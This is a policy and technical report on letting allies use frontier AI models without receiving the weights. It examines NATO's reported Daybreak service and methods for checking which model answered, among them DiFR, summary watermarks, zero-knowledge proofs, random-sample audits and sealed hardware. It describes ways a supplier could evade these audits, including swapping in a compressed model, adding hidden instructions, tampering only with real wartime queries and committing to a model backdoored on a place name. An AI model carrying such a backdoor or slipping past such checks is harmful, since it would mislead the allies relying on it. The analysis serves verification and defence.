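# Verifiable black-box AI access for allies under agreed oversight, as an alternative to sharing model weights

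## What it means to use an AI model without holding it

With black-box access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a user can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, but never holds the model or sees its inner workings. Most people who use AI do so this way, reaching a model in a company's data centre over the internet. States can adopt the same arrangement. A government whose companies build leading models can let an ally use one, for example to search military networks for weaknesses, while the model stays where it is.

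Few states have a comparable model of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, and that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. On the trend it cites, a single training run for a large model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. An ally that cannot keep up may turn to models that anyone can download. It may still want assured access to the most advanced models for a limited set of demanding tasks, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* advises Canberra to work on the terms of its access to American models instead of competing to build such models itself.

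The supplier is the company that owns the model and normally runs it. The supplier state is the government with legal power over that company. The partner is the allied state or organisation, such as NATO, that uses the model.

### Weights, inference and levels of access

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long chain of calculations, which gives a probability for every possible next token, often a word or part of a word. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anyone who has the weights and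 enough computing capacity can do this without permission. They can also change how the model behaves by training it further on other examples, which is called fine-tuning.

People use an AI model through the system around it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from this system, which includes the user interface, the data connections and the safety filters. The same model can sit inside many systems. For instance, OpenAI has two tiers of approval for its cybersecurity customers. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the standard safeguards on the lower tier and refuses fewer requests on the higher one. A partner could therefore receive a service that runs on the promised weights but still differs from what it expected.

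Software testers have long classified access by how much of a program's internals they can see, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply the same categories to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a person designs and sends inputs, then studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities (the likelihoods the model uses to pick its next piece of text) or activations (the intermediate values the network computes). White-box access gives a full view, including the weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change somewhere in the model would alter the result), along with the ability to fine-tune the model.

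Grey-box access varies in degree. Casper and colleagues place de facto white-box access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy the weights, at the end closest to full white-box access. They treat "outside-the-box" access as a separate category, covering source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Hurel and colleagues instead count training data and documentation as part of white-box access. The separate category is more useful for a partner, because a supplier can share its files on how it built and tested a model without handing over the weights.

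### Four arrangements

The table lists four ways a supplier state can share an AI model, ordered by how much the partner holds.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the queries | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial interface | Supplier | Supplier, within its privacy terms | Supplier | Supplier, or the supplier state through it |
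| Dedicated service hosted by the supplier | Supplier | Supplier, as far as the contract and the encryption allow | Supplier, within the agreed terms | Supplier, or the supplier state through it |
| Sealed local deployment | Supplier; the file is in the partner's building, in a form the partner is not meant to be able to read | Partner | Supplier, by delivering a new version | Partner; also the supplier, if the machine needs keys or licences that the supplier renews |
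| Copy of the weights | Partner, as well as the supplier | Partner | Partner | Partner |

Any paying business can use a model through an ordinary commercial interface, but the supplier sets the terms and can change them at will, including which models it offers. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht does not consider this a serious channel for something a state depends on, because the customer usually cannot enforce the conditions of access, has little room to negotiate how the supplier treats privileged data, and deals with young companies that still experiment with their prices and products. The supplier's government can also intervene. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its users.

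With a dedicated service, the supplier or a cloud company it works with still owns the machines, but the partner has negotiated its own terms. These can cover how long the supplier keeps the text, who may look at it and when the model may change. The partner can encrypt the stored record, as the table indicates, but a model cannot answer a question that reaches it only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the customer keeps the record on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the record for signs of misuse, and OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. The partner may also be able to adapt the model. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) suggested that a developer could fine-tune a model at a customer's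 request after vetting the proposed change.

A sealed local deployment runs the model in the partner's own data centre, on hardware meant to keep the weights hidden from the partner. Queries then need never leave the partner's territory. Shevlane listed some early techniques for this, including weights that work properly only with a secret key and licences that expire, but judged the whole approach difficult. Software is harder to control on somebody else's computer, and the developer can no longer see directly how people use it. He accepted that some users have no alternative. His example was self-driving cars, which cannot count on a strong connection, and the same is true of warships.

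A government that holds a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune the model on classified data and use it without involving a commercial vendor. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) emphasises this advantage in discussing the American government's own needs. The copy need not go directly to a partner government's ministries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, as one option for a club of allied states, that a licensed entity in each member state receive the model and offer an interface to users there. Those users would still have black-box access, but the operator would be subject to their own country's law.

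### Why nobody can take a copy back

A supplier can close an account or decline to renew the keys to a sealed machine, but it cannot take back an unencrypted model file once a partner has it. Shevlane argued that information is poorly suited to lending because the giver cannot revoke it after a change of mind and the receiver can easily pass it on. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, say that publicly released models can spread around the world "with no way to retract them", so a single misjudgement could pose a threat indefinitely. Giving a copy to one ally is a much smaller step than public release, but a leak from that ally could have the same result.

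Copying a model takes far less hardware than running it. At one byte per number, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. To run the model, its maker recommends sixty-four or more accelerators (the specialised chips that do AI calculations), and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that weights are of little use without a data centre able to run them. This hardware requirement protects the supplier state against a lone thief, but much less against a rival government, which already has data centres.

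The supplier state therefore worries less about the partner than about who might steal the model from it. A copy in an allied capital gives foreign intelligence services another target, behind defences that the supplier neither built nor controls. Hurel and colleagues, writing about independent testers rather than governments with their own copies, put model theft first in their list of seven security risks from outside access. A thief can also train the safeguards out of a stolen model, and the supplier would have no log of what the model did afterwards.

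In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control for the first time. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 computational operations in training and gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the statute it was based on remains in force. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a similar attempt in the 1990s, when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

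The case against sharing weights rests on how large and permanent the loss would be if one ally failed to protect its copy, and it gets stronger with every additional holder. It doesn't depend on any given ally being likely to fail. Allies keep some of each other's most sensitive secrets, often for decades. Even if the weights stay at home, a user can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggested capping the number of queries as a defence.

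### Structured access: the origin of the idea

The proposal to let people use a model without giving them the model itself was first made with the general public in mind. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named it "structured access" in a 2022 chapter. AI researchers were arguing at the time over whether to publish their models or keep them secret. Shevlane thought this choice too narrow, because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can provide only the tool, much as a keycard gives its holder access to certain rooms of a building without revealing how to construct one.

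Part of the argument was that partial secrecy does not work for AI models. Shevlane wrote that with "how to" information, there is no sweet spot at which users know enough to do good but too little to do harm. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model but held back the last piece of code, which generates text. Users without that code could do nothing with the chatbot, while those who found a substitute online could use it fully. An interface allows finer control. The existing example was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that approved customers reached through the company's servers. OpenAI prohibited certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations. It could also narrow or withdraw the service if a model turned out to do damage. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane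 valued this option because the harms of a technology often become clear only when it is too late to undo them.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He suggested placing it within a wider framework in which governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities, or the company could delegate such decisions to a neutral third party. The objection is harder to answer when the customer is a government responsible for its own defence, because it will not readily accept another country's regulator as neutral. Structured access as Shevlane described it mainly protects the public from the user. An ally would also need protection from the supplier, and a way to verify that protection.

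### OpenAI's service to NATO

One arrangement of this general kind already operates at scale. OpenAI announced at a NATO technology conference in Izmir on 17 November 2026 that it was giving the alliance access to its cybersecurity models, as The Straits Times reported in *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, gets this access through Daybreak, OpenAI's range of products for defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the purposes as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, a figure that includes both input and output text and measures only volume.

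Work elsewhere in Europe gives some evidence of what such access can achieve. The EU's cybersecurity agencies, ENISA and CERT-EU, examined 27 software projects with several advanced models, including OpenAI's, without needing the weights. The models flagged 220 possible problems, according to Libero's *OpenAI entra nella difesa informatica della Nato*. The software's maintainers had assessed 88 of these and confirmed 84. That is a high rate, but 132 findings remain open, and the maintainers may not have picked the 88 at random.

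Much less is public about who oversees the service. OpenAI says it remains fully committed to NATO's principles for responsible AI, and that Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise it supported, emphasized human oversight of AI agents. The announcement mentions no outside overseer or right of audit. It also omits the location of the servers, the rules for NATO's data and the price, and Libero lists the networks involved among the matters still to be clarified. Public sources therefore do not show whether NATO has a dedicated service or something closer to the ordinary commercial one. The alliance does not seem to regard its choice of supplier as final. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said in remarks carried by Yeni Şafak that data on token consumption would help the agency compare competing solutions.

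OpenAI publishes general terms for Daybreak but does not state whether they apply to NATO. Under these terms, OpenAI approves each customer, and a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Approved customers must arrange separately for OpenAI to keep none of their data. Customers may not pass the service on to third parties, a rule that would need interpretation in an alliance of sovereign members. The available models also change, and one of the specialised cyber models leaves OpenAI's programming interface on 1 February 2027. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds a business identity check and, for programs that call the most restricted model, a list of approved network addresses. For security firms that build Daybreak into their own services, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) mentions logging, monitoring and defined scopes of work. These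 measures let the supplier check on the customer, but the published terms give the customer no equivalent way to establish which model answered it. NATO may have negotiated one, but neither side has announced it.

### The case for access, in six premises

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states "do not need to own the frontier to secure their critical systems" if they have assured access to enough capability and a fallback. Applied to allies, the claim is that access to a model can substitute for holding its weights. This depends on six premises, all of which must hold, because a service can be useful, private and well tested and still stop working in the first week of a war.

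1. **Use gives the partner what it needs from the model.** The partner wants the model's answers and the work it can do, and can have these without possessing the file.
2. **The partner can verify which model it gets.** It has evidence beyond the supplier's word that the promised model, and no weaker or altered one, produced the answers.
3. **The partner can test that model well enough to trust it.** Such tests as the partner can run, mostly from outside, are sufficient for the purposes it has in mind, military ones included.
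4. **Both sides' secrets stay protected.** The supplier does not learn the partner's plans and weaknesses from its queries, and neither the partner nor a thief can rebuild the model from its answers.
5. **The service will be there when the partner needs it.** This covers a crisis, and also a quarrel between the two governments.
6. **Breaches will come to light and will have consequences.** An overseer whom both sides accept can find out whether each is keeping to the terms, and a side that breaks them pays a price for it.

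## Checking which model actually answered

Model substitution means promising one model and serving another, which may be weaker or altered. A user who sees only the answers may never notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's temptation to bill for a large model while running a small one that costs less. A company may also send requests to another version because its machines are busy. The second of the six premises, that an ally can verify which model it gets, depends on whether anyone outside the company can detect substitution.

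A supplier can also secretly substitute a compressed version of the promised model, storing each weight in, say, 8 bits instead of 16. This compression, called quantization, halves the memory the model needs and slightly changes its answers. The supplier can also keep the weights unchanged and alter the hidden instructions that many services place before the user's text. With one added sentence, it could tell the model to avoid a subject or play down a certain kind of warning. A useful promise therefore has to specify more than the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a full specification that also fixes the numerical precision, the settings for choosing tokens and the source of randomness. An ally would want to add the hidden instructions and the filters around the model.

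Some deviations are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Some outside companies serving Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model called other software. An honest supplier therefore has its own reasons to want a good check.

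### Tests on the answers alone

The weakest checks use only the text the model returns. Cai and colleagues tested several of these checks on openly available models, where they had a true copy for comparison, and looked for ways a dishonest supplier could evade each one.

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Many models name their family or maker, but direct questions about their size or precision got a correct answer less than 5 per cent of the time. The supplier can also dictate the reply. Identification became far less accurate when researchers gave three other companies' models a hidden instruction saying they were LLaMA, made by Meta.

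A second program, called a classifier, can learn to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, classifiers were about 98 per cent accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80 per cent accurate at telling larger and smaller members of one family apart. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per version to tell four models from their compressed copies, but accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

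Standard tests are little better at detecting compression. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 78.17 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84. An auditor would have to repeat the test many times to confirm such a small gap. The supplier can make the result harder to interpret by keeping its temperature secret (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), because a high temperature also lowers scores. Because the questions are public, a supplier can also recognise them and send them to the real model, while giving everyone else a cheaper one.

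The most careful of these tests compares two sets of answers, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures the distance between the sets, then shuffles answers between them a thousand times to find out how large a distance chance alone produces. For the smaller models, the test caught compression in fewer than a fifth of trials, even when every answer came from the compressed copy. It did better on larger models, but when the supplier used the compressed copy for only 20 per cent of answers, the test flagged the service no more often than it would have by chance. It can also flag honest services, since running the same model on different software sometimes produces a large distance.

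In all these tests, the supplier reads each query before it decides which model will answer, so it can cheat on only some queries, or only on those that don't look like a test.

### Token probabilities

A service can also return token probabilities, which carry much more information than the chosen word alone. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities can reveal whether a model has been compressed or replaced with a slightly different version, if the auditor has a reference copy to compare against. Different chips and software change the probabilities slightly, so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

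The supplier can withhold token probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave them for the twenty most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's gave none. Companies have a good reason to withhold them, because they also help anyone who wants to copy the model. A supplier that does provide them could give genuine values only for queries that look like an audit. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method they examined is reliable against a determined supplier. They are more hopeful about attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running.

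### Replaying the calculation

An auditor who repeats the calculation on a copy of the model can get a different answer. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on the chip and on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model given the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness produced 80 different answers.

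DiFR gets round the problem by checking the supplier's answer token by token instead of writing a new one. It works as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a seed, a starting number from which any computer generates the same series of seemingly random numbers.
2. The supplier's model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds to each score a number from the series, multiplied by the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total.
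3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a reference copy of the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again.
4. At each position the verifier adds the same random numbers to its own scores and works out which token should have won.
5. If the supplier chose that token, the gap is zero. Otherwise the gap is the winning total minus the total of the supplier's token.
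6. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines known to be honest.

The gap at one position is (ℓ_w + T·g_w) − (ℓ_s + T·g_s). Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its random number, T is the temperature, w is the token that should have been chosen, and s is the token the supplier sent.

With an honest supplier, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match exactly. In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion weights, the researchers could almost perfectly detect compression to 4 bits from 300 tokens of output. Detecting a subtler change, compression of only the model's working memory of the conversation, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A supplier can defeat simpler statistics by adjusting the temperature until the averages look right, but this failed against DiFR because the shared seed almost fully determines the next token.

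In one variant, the supplier sends a condensed record of the model's internal values, and the verifier compares it with its own record. This method needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. However, a matching record doesn't prove that the promised model generated the answer. The supplier could write any text it liked, run the promised model over that text and send a perfectly matching record.

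Both versions require the verifier to hold the weights, as Karvonen and colleagues state. Users can check a company that serves an open model, and a company can check its own machines, but an ally without the weights would need someone else to keep the reference copy. An agency of the supplier state could do this, but the ally would then be trusting the government it wants to check. An overseer accepted by both sides could instead run the copy inside the supplier's secure building, so that the weights never left. The ally would have to show this overseer its prompts and answers, some of them secret.

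A simpler check needs no shared seed. The user sets the temperature to zero, so the model should always output the most likely token, and the verifier confirms that it did. This catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest supplier could run the right model at temperature zero and a worse one for all other requests.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this summary to carry a secret mark. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor gets access to each model it offers. The auditor uses a secret key to pick a different set of tokens for each model, about 30 per cent of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. To check an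 answer later, the auditor needs only the published summary and the name of the model the supplier claims to have used. The auditor counts that model's favoured tokens in the summary and checks whether there are as many as the model should produce.

In the main tests, on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the auditor set the threshold so that it would wrongly accuse an honest supplier 1 per cent of the time. It then caught 99.9 per cent of substitutions on mathematical tasks, 97.5 per cent on general tasks and all of them on programming tasks. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate to 79 per cent, and to 57 per cent for the hardest pair of models. In the worst case of forgery, where a substitute model was trained on marked summaries, 63 per cent of its summaries passed the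 audit. Compression was sometimes hard to detect. With the smallest model on programming tasks, the auditor noticed an 8-bit copy less than 4 per cent of the time.

This method appeals to allies because nobody needs the weights once the service is running, though the supplier must still cooperate at the start and run the auditor's add-on. The mark covers only the summary, so a supplier could have the promised model write the summaries and another model write the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the summary unless something else ties the summary to the answer.

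### Commitments

A supplier can use cryptography to commit to a particular model without giving the ally a copy. It runs the model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and publishes the string, called a commitment. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. A supplier that publishes its model's string in January therefore cannot present a different file in June and claim it is the same model.

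A model file is too large to hash again at every check, so designers use a Merkle tree. The supplier cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single top hash is left. This hash is the commitment. To show that a block belongs to the model, the supplier reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level below the top. A file of a million blocks requires about twenty of these hashes. The supplier can also mix a secret random number into the commitment so that outsiders cannot use it to test guesses about the file's contents.

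A commitment alone doesn't show which model produced an answer. A supplier could commit to an excellent model and serve customers with a different one, so the ally needs evidence that the committed weights produced the specific answer it received.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof supplies that evidence and reveals nothing else about the weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a design that follows the structure of a language model, which passes numbers through a series of layers.

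1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the ally's prompt and keeps the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
3. It commits to those numbers at every boundary between layers.
4. For each layer it produces a proof that the outgoing numbers follow from the incoming numbers and the committed weights.
5. The verifier checks every proof. It also checks that the numbers leaving one layer are the ones entering the next, that the first set belongs to the prompt and that the last set gives the answer.

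Most of the checking happens in the fourth step. The software rewrites a layer's arithmetic as a very large system of equations, then combines them into one using random values that the supplier cannot predict when it commits to its numbers. If even one equation is false, the combined equation will almost certainly be false too, so the verifier can test the whole system without seeing what is in it. Some functions inside a language model cannot be written as simple arithmetic, and for these Wang uses tables of 65,536 precomputed values. The chance that a false answer passes is around 3 in 10^37.

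This protects the supplier's secrets from the ally but doesn't protect the ally's, because the supplier still reads the prompt. The input also includes any hidden instructions the supplier adds. A proof that covers only the ally's text will fail if the supplier has added any. If the terms permit hidden instructions, the supplier has to commit to those too, or it can change them freely and still produce a valid proof.

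The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computation. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, was among the first systems to handle models with billions of weights. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, it took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds to produce the proof for one pass through a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The table compares zkLLM on a smaller Llama 2 model with NanoZK and a lightweight method from March 2026.

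| System | Model | Supplier's time | Proof size | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights (projected) | about 14 min, or 2 min on 12 graphics processors | about 83 kB | about 6 min, or 30 s on 12 processor threads | Wang |
| Lightweight method | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5.8 ms to commit | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms | Anchuri and colleagues |

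The first and third rows come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), which timed both systems on the same desktop computer and took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper. The NanoZK row is an extrapolation, because Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers and GPT-2 Small is 768 wide. At a width of 128, one layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. NanoZK's strength is that each part has its own small proof, so different machines can produce and check the proofs in parallel.

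Other measurements on small models look just as slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 for GPT-2 Large, on an input of only 16 tokens. But the field is moving quickly. *Sable* (2026), from November, proved a run of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds on a graphics processor, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Anchuri and colleagues report that proofs of this kind typically have a thousandfold overhead or more. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), also from November, is designed for commercial services and fixes the weights by a commitment at publication.

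An overhead of fifty times is too much for every request, since the supplier would need about fifty data centres to do the work of one, but it is practical for a few important requests. However, Kimi K3 has more than two hundred times as many weights as the largest model in the zkLLM figures, and the computation required may not grow in proportion to size.

### A cheaper proof and what it gives up

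The lightweight method of Anchuri and colleagues produces its evidence in milliseconds because it examines only a small part of the calculation. A model consists of many artificial neurons, each of which takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights and passes on a result. The supplier commits to every neuron's result. The verifier then picks one neuron in the last layer at random, and the supplier reveals that neuron's result, its weights and the numbers that went into it. The verifier redoes the neuron's calculation. It then picks one of the neurons that supplied those numbers and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

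If a different model produced the answer, its numbers will not fit the committed weights, and the mismatch should appear somewhere along the path. The researchers tested this on two closely related models, the basic Llama 2 model and its chat version, and found a measurable difference on every path they tried. They also attempted forgeries by searching for internal numbers that would make the true model appear to have given a false answer. None of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

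A skilled cheat can do better by altering very little. If the supplier falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, a random path has at most a 1 in N chance of passing through it. The layers of this Llama model are at least 4,096 neurons wide, so catching such a change with 95 per cent probability would take more than 12,000 paths, and the method would lose most of its speed. Anchuri and colleagues show that the method detects a supplier that runs another model and withstands the particular forgeries they tried, but they leave the security of language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

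The method also gives up secrecy, because the supplier reveals the weights along the path in plain form, close to a million per check if each takes four bytes. An ally that asked for thousands of checks could collect a considerable part of a 7-billion-weight model, which black-box access is meant to prevent. The researchers propose wrapping the path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they have not built this yet. Until somebody does, the method is better suited to an overseer who is allowed to see the weights than to the ally.

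### Checking a random sample

Proofs that take a lot of computation become practical if the supplier has to produce only a few and cannot tell in advance which answers it will have to prove. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete audit on this principle. The supplier commits to its model once. With every answer, it also returns a commitment to the token scores behind it, and it stores the scores themselves, about a kilobyte per token, for a set period. An auditor sends queries that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer and its commitment, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof of how far the recorded scores lie from those the committed model gives at full precision. A few tiny differences are normal, but many large ones suggest that the supplier used another model or a compressed copy.

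In tests on models of up to 70 billion weights, ordinary service slowed by about 1 per cent or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer. The prototype made its proofs inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so it still relies on trusted hardware, although the paper describes the audit as not needing any.

The arithmetic of sampling is simple. Suppose the supplier tampers with a share f of all requests, and the auditor checks n of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

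1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1 per cent and n is 300, then 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the chance of detection is about 95 per cent. If f is 0.1 per cent, the same chance of detection takes about 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs 3/f checks. This number does not depend on the total volume of traffic, which is why the method seems to require so little checking for a service with millions of users.

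Real checks miss some tampered answers, which the formula does not account for. With thresholds that would falsely accuse an honest supplier less than once in 100,000 requests, Guo and colleagues detected at least 42 per cent of answers from a smaller model, but in the hardest case only 1.3 per cent of answers from a compressed copy. If a check detects a share d of tampered answers, the chance of catching the supplier at least once in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − f·d)^n. In their example, a supplier cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a check detects 1 per cent of the tampered answers, which again leads to about 3,000 checks. If a supplier used a compressed copy for only 1 per cent of requests, catching it could take some 23,000 checks at the 1.3 per cent detection rate.

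### A cheat that happens only once

Guo and colleagues assume that the supplier cheats to save money and does so on at least 10 per cent of requests. This is reasonable for a company, since substituting a cheaper model on one request in a million saves almost nothing. But a government might substitute a model only once, to make an ally overlook an intrusion or misjudge a convoy, and serve the right model for the rest of the year.

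Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare alterations at the scale of NATO's use, which is up to 300 billion tokens a month. At an illustrative average of 10,000 tokens per request, that would be up to 30 million requests. If the supplier state altered ten of them, an auditor who checked 3,000 at random would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the month's requests. Because each proof takes 400 times the computing power of a normal request, those checks would take a hundred times the computing power of the service itself.

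Disguising the auditor's queries as real requests also fails. An auditor can invent queries that resemble routine ones, but a request with live coordinates and the names of real units is hard to imitate, especially when the supplier state has its own intelligence services. If that state tampers only with genuine wartime requests, none of the answers the auditor receives will be altered, and no number of checks will detect the tampering.

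A better approach is to let the ally choose which answers the supplier must prove. In a scheme like IMMACULATE, the supplier commits to its record when it answers, before it knows whether anyone will ask for a proof. The ally could demand one for every important answer. Two hundred proofs a day, each taking fifty times the computation of a normal request, would add about 1 per cent to the computation for a million daily requests. The ally would not need to estimate how often the supplier cheats, because it would check every important answer.

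An ally can verify an answer before acting on it only if there is time to wait for the proof. A planner choosing between two supply routes can spare a few minutes, but a crew under missile attack cannot. The ally also may not know at the time which answer will turn out to be decisive, so the supplier would have to keep its records for months instead of deleting them after a short period. The supplier can also learn which questions the ally cares about from the proofs it requests, unless the ally requests some for trivial questions too. A proof that arrives after the battle can establish guilt but cannot undo the result, though a government at war may accept that limitation.

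Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that raise the supplier's costs, but a state can afford them. It could run the promised model on the same question fifty times and send the least helpful answer. All fifty answers come from the right weights, so a proof that didn't cover how the model drew its random numbers would pass. To prevent this, the ally has to fix the seed, as in DiFR, and the proof has to cover the choice of tokens as well as the scores. *Sable* already includes that step with almost no overhead.

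### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Even a perfect check would establish only that the committed weights produced this answer from this input, and those weights may themselves be bad. A state that wanted to mislead an ally in wartime could have the model trained beforehand to give worse advice whenever a certain place name appears, and commit to that model. It would not need to switch models at the crucial moment, and every proof would pass, including the one for the harmful answer. Wang explicitly leaves training and poisoned data out of scope, and Anchuri and colleagues assume that the commitment was correct when training ended.

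Some researchers want to extend proofs to training itself, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does for language models. Such a proof could show that a supplier followed a stated procedure on a fixed set of data. Someone would still have to judge whether the procedure and data were sound, and whether the model is good at the ally's tasks.

An ally also cannot tell from a commitment whether the supplier state uses the same model itself. Two governments could compare fingerprints if the supplier computed both the same way. If it mixed a different random number into each, identical weights would give different strings, and it would have to prove separately that the weights match. The supplier state would also have to disclose the fingerprint of the model its own forces run, which it may regard as a military secret. Without that disclosure, an ally could verify every answer from an older model and never learn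 that a better one exists. Separately, the supplier state might openly reserve a weaker version for certain countries. Even matching fingerprints would cover only the weights, not the hidden instructions that each government's version receives.

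## Running the model on the partner's soil in sealed hardware

A supplier that hosts the model can read a query before deciding how to answer it, so it could cheat on a single wartime request. A sealed local deployment removes that opportunity but puts the weights in the partner's building, where the hardware has to keep them hidden from the partner. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this, a detailed plan that other companies can build from, last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA says the plan gives the supplier exclusive control of the weights without letting it see the queries or answers.

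### Trusted execution environments

Encryption can protect a model's weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever operates the computer can then normally read them in its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip whose contents the operator should not be able to read or change. Engineers call this technique confidential computing.

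The chip encrypts what it writes to memory, using a key that no software can read. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. These hashes, called measurements, form a record of everything the machine has loaded. The chip signs the record with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed record is the attestation, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer's certificates can check it remotely.

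Ordinary processors have offered sealed environments for many years, but AI models do most of their calculation on accelerators. In 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first accelerator to offer them. When eight H100s worked together, the data passing between them was unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic for up to eight chips (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), which is too few for the largest models, such as Kimi K3. Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA presented in January 2026, is the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack of 72 accelerators (StorageReview, *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*). In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA says the protected rack runs nearly as fast as an unprotected one.

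When elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation for AI accelerators in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, only NVIDIA's seemed to have the protection built into the chip, while Google's and Amazon's did not. Anthropic uses chips from all three makers, so a supplier like it could serve a model from any of them at home but would have to choose NVIDIA's for a sealed deployment abroad.

### From delivery to the first answer

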